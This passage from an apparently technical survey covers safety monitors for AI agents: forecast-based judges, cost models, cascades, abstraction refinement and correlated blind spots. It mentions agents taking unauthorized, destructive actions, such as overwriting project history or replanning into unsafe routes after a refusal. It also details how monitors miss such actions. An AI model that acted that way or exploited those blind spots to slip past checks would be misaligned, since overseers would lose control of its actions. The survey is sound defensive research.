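A separate judge could use the forecasts instead, but judges have trouble with them too. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a judge choose among three proposed actions at each step of 360 desktop tasks. In some runs, the judge also received real screenshots of each action's result, which the researchers got by running the actions and then resetting the virtual machine. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 steps per task.

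| Judge receives | No tutorial | Tutorial for the task |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Text forecast, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

The tutorial added ten points. Real screenshots of future states added three without the tutorial and almost nothing with it. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 2,116 failed runs in which the agent had real screenshots. Most often, the agent failed to recognize whether the task was finished. The next most common cause was failing to work out which action made progress. A safety judge could do better, because a safety breach may be easier to recognize in a screenshot than progress is.

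More generally, a forecast may add little because the world model computes it from the current observation and the proposed action. If the judge already receives both, the forecast contains no new evidence about the hidden state. It can help only if the world model has learned something about the system that the judge hasn't, or derives a consequence that the judge would miss. Sandbox results and real screenshots can provide new evidence because they come from the true state.

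Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, measured how much predicted screens add for phone agents. They define a world model's decision value as how much higher a judge scores when trained with the model's forecasts than without them. The score is the probability that a correct action ranks above an incorrect one. The agent's own confidence scored 0.775, and a judge trained without forecasts scored 0.957. Adding predicted screens changed the judge's score by less than 0.001.

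On live AndroidWorld tasks, all three agents also had higher success rates with the trained judge without forecasts than with an untrained judge with them. Llama-4 Maverick, for example, succeeded on 34.5% of tasks with the trained judge and 25.3% with the untrained one. On a set of small web tasks, however, one of the two agents did better with the untrained judge with forecasts, succeeding on 38.9% of tasks compared with 32.0%.

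The labels in these tests mark the right action, which is often fairly obvious from the current screen. It is less obvious whether a cup will slip from a gripper, and WAtcher's trained guard prevented more hazards when it received predicted pictures.

### Forecasts that separate one action from another

Forecasts may be more useful if the world model is trained on the kind of choice it will inform. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses 7,730 decision points where recorded agents took different actions from the same web page. The world model describes what one action will lead to. A judge sees only this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed an alternative. The world model is rewarded if the judge picks the right page, so it learns to describe what distinguishes the two outcomes.

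On held-out examples, the judge picked the right page 80.80% of the time. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole next page scored 47.77%, no better than guessing, probably because most of a page stays the same whatever the agent does. WebDreamer, the best of the existing web world models tested, scored 74.51%.

The descriptions also helped an agent complete tasks. On WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o succeeded 13.94% of the time when it proposed one action per step, 21.82% when it proposed five and picked one, and 28.48% when it also had the forecasts. The last gain is about 11 tasks out of 165.

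In a separate test, a trained ranker put the preferred action above all four alternatives in 72.7% of cases with these forecasts and 55.8% without any. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found no benefit for a trained judge. Theirs is the cleaner comparison because they trained both of their judges themselves, whereas the 55.8% comes from an earlier paper's training run.

A safety monitor would need different training pairs. For the share-link click, mentioning the "link copied" banner is enough to distinguish the result from renaming the folder, so the world model could earn the full reward without mentioning who can open the link. Training for safety would use pairs like those proposed earlier for testing monitors, in which the same click makes a folder public in only one case. The judge would need the permission records, and the world model's input would have to include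 the folder's link setting.

DreamGuard and JANUS already train their forecasts for safety. Lin and colleagues train DreamGuard's predicted vector to support a risk score that rises as a recorded hazard approaches, which makes the vector more likely to retain early signs of danger. When Xiong and colleagues decoupled forecasting from judging in JANUS's training, the average attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 25.4%.

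## Choosing and combining levels

A more detailed forecast is worth paying for only if it prevents enough extra harm. A designer can estimate this by adding up three costs:

total cost = checks × cost per check + false acceptances × harm + false refusals × delay

Here "harm" is the average cost of a harmful action that gets through, and "delay" is the cost of refusing a harmless one.

Suppose an office agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and each false refusal counts as a loss of 1 unit. A text check adds a loss of 0.01 units per action, misses 3 harmful actions and wrongly refuses 200 harmless ones. A structured check, which predicts the changed records, adds 0.05 units per action, misses 1 harmful action and wrongly refuses 500 harmless ones.

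| Check | Cost of checks | Cost of delay | Misses | Total if harm is 1,000 | Total if harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 200 | 3 | 3,300 | 600 |
| Structured | 500 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The structured check costs 700 more in checks and delay but stops two more harmful actions, so it is cheaper overall when each harmful action costs more than 350.

A refusal makes the agent plan again, which is partly why enforcement used about six times as many tokens in Zhao and colleagues' workflows. Replanning causes delay, and it can also lead the agent to another unsafe route, as happened in the customer-transaction study that Dantas and colleagues describe.

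A monitor's thresholds can imply a value for harm even if nobody has stated one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by giving the false refusal rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, this weighting would treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false refusal. With that valuation, the office in the example should choose the text check.

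### Estimating the misses

The number of misses matters most in this calculation. If harm is 1,000, one extra miss counts as much as 1,000 false refusals. If the structured check stopped only one more harmful action than the text check, the break-even value would rise from 350 to 700.

The number of misses is also the hardest to estimate, because the test includes so few harmful actions. The text check missed 3 of 10, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and its total cost could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,800. The structured check's total could be from about 1,000 to 5,500, so the test doesn't reliably show which check has the lower total. Uncertainty about the text check's false refusals changes its total by only about 30 either way.

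Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that monitors Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by checking commands before they run. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous ones. The rate of wrongful blocks is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Each of the 52 dangerous actions had also been refused by an employee or flagged in a later review, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. A monitor may be especially likely to miss that harm too.

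As with rare spills in video forecasts, random tests often miss rare failures. If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, a test of 1,000 independent runs has a 37% chance of missing it.

The failure may then be much more common in use than in testing. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a world model that simulated a cart but left out a wall. With the wall in its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs touched it, so the faulty model could easily pass a test. But a planner using that model drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the model predicted a large reward on the other side. A miss rate measured on random actions may therefore greatly underestimate the miss rate for an agent that searches for high rewards.

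### Refining a coarse description

A designer can start with a very coarse description and add detail only where it removes a false warning. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed this method to check hardware designs. It repeats four steps:

1. Build an abstract model. One description can follow another if any true state with the first description can lead to any true state with the second.
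2. Search the model for a path to harm. If there is none, the system is safe and the process ends.
3. Test whether the path is real by tracking which true states could follow it from the start. If any can reach the end, report a real danger.
4. If none can, the warning is false. Find the description where the path breaks, split it so that the false path disappears, and return to step 1.

Suppose the rule is that no outsider may open the contract drafts. Their folder starts unshared, with its link setting on "team only", and the agent can share a link or change the setting. The first description records only whether the folder is unshared, shared or opened by an outsider.

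| Round | Path to harm | Result of the test | Distinction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share the folder; an outsider opens it | False, because outsiders can't open a team-only link | Splits "shared" by link setting |
| 2 | Share the folder with a public link; an outsider opens it | False, because the folder starts as team-only | Splits "unshared" by link setting |
| 3 | Change the setting to "anyone"; share the folder; an outsider opens it | Real | None |

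The final description includes the link setting but not the file names, the contents or the app. A shield built on this description would let the agent share the team-only folder but stop it from sharing the folder after making links public.

If no path to harm remains in the simplified description, the real system can't break the rule. For finite systems and a broad class of rules, Clarke and colleagues prove that the process always ends with either a proof of safety or a real path to harm. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, the process found a subtle error after three refinements. The description may still be more detailed than necessary, because finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so the process approximates it. In continuous systems the splitting might never end, so engineers set a limit.

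As with a shield, the proof holds only if the abstract model includes every transition the real system can make. Refinement only checks warnings, and a missing transition doesn't produce one. Refinement can therefore remove false refusals, but it can't find false acceptances caused by an incomplete model.

Samples can't fully close this gap, as the sticking door example showed. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 10,000 samples show only that, with 95% confidence, the unobserved transitions have a total probability below about 10%.

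When no complete model exists, designers can refine rules using labeled runs. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and looks for predicates that separate the harmful runs the rules missed from the harmless runs they wrongly flagged. For example, a rule against destructive file commands might gain an exception for temporary files. On coding tasks, false alarms fell from 31 to 2 and misses from 1 to 0. On household robot tasks, misses fell from 35 to 3, but false alarms rose from 0 to 4.

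These results are probably too favorable. Ma and colleagues say they come from held-out runs, but the robot results cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, and the same final scores appear in their results on the refinement data. The method also provides measured accuracy rather than a proof. Its advantage is that it can learn from missed harm as well as false alarms.

Claude Code's monitor now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, a distinction much like the link setting (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic made this and other changes after the safety company Apollo Research tested the monitor with synthetic attacks. Together, the changes reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

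### Cascades

A monitor can also use two levels together. A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on every action and a more detailed check on only some of them, usually those where the first result is uncertain. SeerGuard's two stages work differently, because its action check runs on every action. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the score from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, refuses those above the upper one, and sends the rest to another language model. One such cascade had a lower error than that language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

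*StepShield* (2026) reports a smaller saving for a monitor of agents' actions. Simple pattern rules handled 74.2% of steps at almost no cost, so the language model judged only the rest.

In a cascade, the detailed check can't stop a harmful action it never receives. In the office example, suppose the text check gives uncertain results for 1,000 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and sends them to the structured check. The text check accepts the other 2 harmful actions with high confidence, and the structured check misses 1 of the 8 it receives.

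| Design | Cost of checks | Cost of delay | Misses | Total if harm is 1,000 | Total if harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text check on everything | 100 | 200 | 3 | 3,300 | 600 |
| Structured check on everything | 500 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Cascade for uncertain actions | 150 | 50 | 3 | 3,200 | 500 |
| Cascade for uncertain or irreversible actions | 200 | 100 | 1 | 1,300 | 400 |

If harm is 100, the simple cascade has a lower total loss than either check alone, but if harm is 1,000, its loss is much higher than that of using the structured check on everything. The total would still be 2,150 with a perfect detailed check, because 2 harmful actions never reach it.

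The last design also sends every irreversible action to the structured check, whatever the text check concludes. In this example, that adds 1,000 actions, including the 2 harmful ones that the text check accepted. It is the cheapest design at both values, but only because those 2 actions happened to be irreversible and the monitor could recognize that they were. Anthropic applies the same idea in reverse in Claude Code, whose monitor doesn't check edits to files inside the project because version control can undo them.

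Claude Code's monitor is also a cascade and has the same limit. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and only the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons at length. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the monitor missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage can only approve actions that the first would have blocked, so it can't bring the miss rate below 6.6%.

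Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a delay. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the second stage is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a delay, even ignoring the resources needed to run that stage. But a monitor that wrongly blocks one action in twelve may annoy users so much that they turn it off.

### Shared blind spots

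A monitor could instead run both checks on every action and block the action if either check flags it. If the text check misses 30% of harmful actions and the structured check misses 10%, the pair misses only 3%, provided their errors are independent. If the text check misses everything the structured check misses, the pair still misses 10%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors alone and in pairs on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. Pattern rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

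Improving one check may also not help the pair catch more. An extra rule pack reduced the number of harmful actions the rules missed on their own by 20%, but it caught none that any group of three judges had missed. Yang's results don't cover attackers who adapt to the monitor, and the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in an unfamiliar domain.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was equivalent to only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better judges may not be more independent.

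People may not be a reliable backup either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 143 times, while Claude Code's monitor blocked it 937 times. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent of the monitor's. A designer who counts every "ask the user" verdict as a catch will therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands get through.

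Giving the checks different evidence seems more useful than giving them different formats. If a screenshot doesn't show the link setting, adding a text forecast to an image forecast won't help, but adding a check that reads the permission record will.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this idea on payments, using twelve small language models that each read one of three sources. One rule approved a payment only if the models approving it had read at least two different sources. It was as safe as the best vote-counting rule but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. It didn't stop every attack, but adding a program that compares the payment's fields fixed the failure in the attacks tested.

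### Matching hazards to levels

Different hazards depend on different variables, so a monitor may need several kinds of forecast for one agent. The table lists the variable that determines each hazard and the levels of abstraction that can represent that variable.

| Hazard | Deciding variable | Levels that can carry it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Distance to the obstacle compared with stopping distance | Physical quantities; images or latent vectors if the sensors detect the obstacle | Objects the sensors miss |
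| Spill | Whether the container is open and full, and how it will move | Latent vectors or images trained on spills; predicates for simple rules | Hidden contents, unless the robot has a touch sensor |
| Public file permission | Who can open the file, and whether it is confidential | Database records or predicates; text if the predictor receives the setting | Settings that aren't on the screen |
| Unwanted purchase | Whether the user authorized this item, price and seller | Structured fields for the order; text for the user's request | Vague or outdated consent |
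| Misleading message | What the recipient will believe, compared with the facts | Text; structured fields for names, dates and amounts | True statements that create a false impression |

To forecast collisions, a monitor often needs only a coarse grid far from the obstacle. Peper and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that must stay at least 5 units from an obstacle. Refinement can split the grid cells involved in false warnings and leave the others large.

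For spills, the best level depends on how much precision the task needs. AutoSpec's predicates include "carrying liquid", which is enough for a rule against carrying drinks near electronics. Determining whether a particular tilt will spill the drink requires a forecast of the motion, preferably from a latent state trained for safety, like the one from the separate encoder in the maze.

A purchase monitor needs the user's request as well as a forecast of the next state, because even a perfectly forecast order confirmation could follow either a purchase the user wanted or one the agent made on its own initiative. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in Claude Code, the monitor identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A program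 can check an order's price and seller against the request, but a language model or the user has to decide whether a vague request covers the purchase.

For messages, the monitor has to predict how the recipient will interpret the words. A program can check an amount or a delivery date against company records. But "We have never missed a deadline" could be literally true of a company that has never had a deadline, so the same check would find no error. Detecting the misleading implication requires a language model with access to the company's history that can predict what a customer would infer. Competent reviewers may still disagree about whether the sentence is misleading, so the monitor should ask the user when the message is important.
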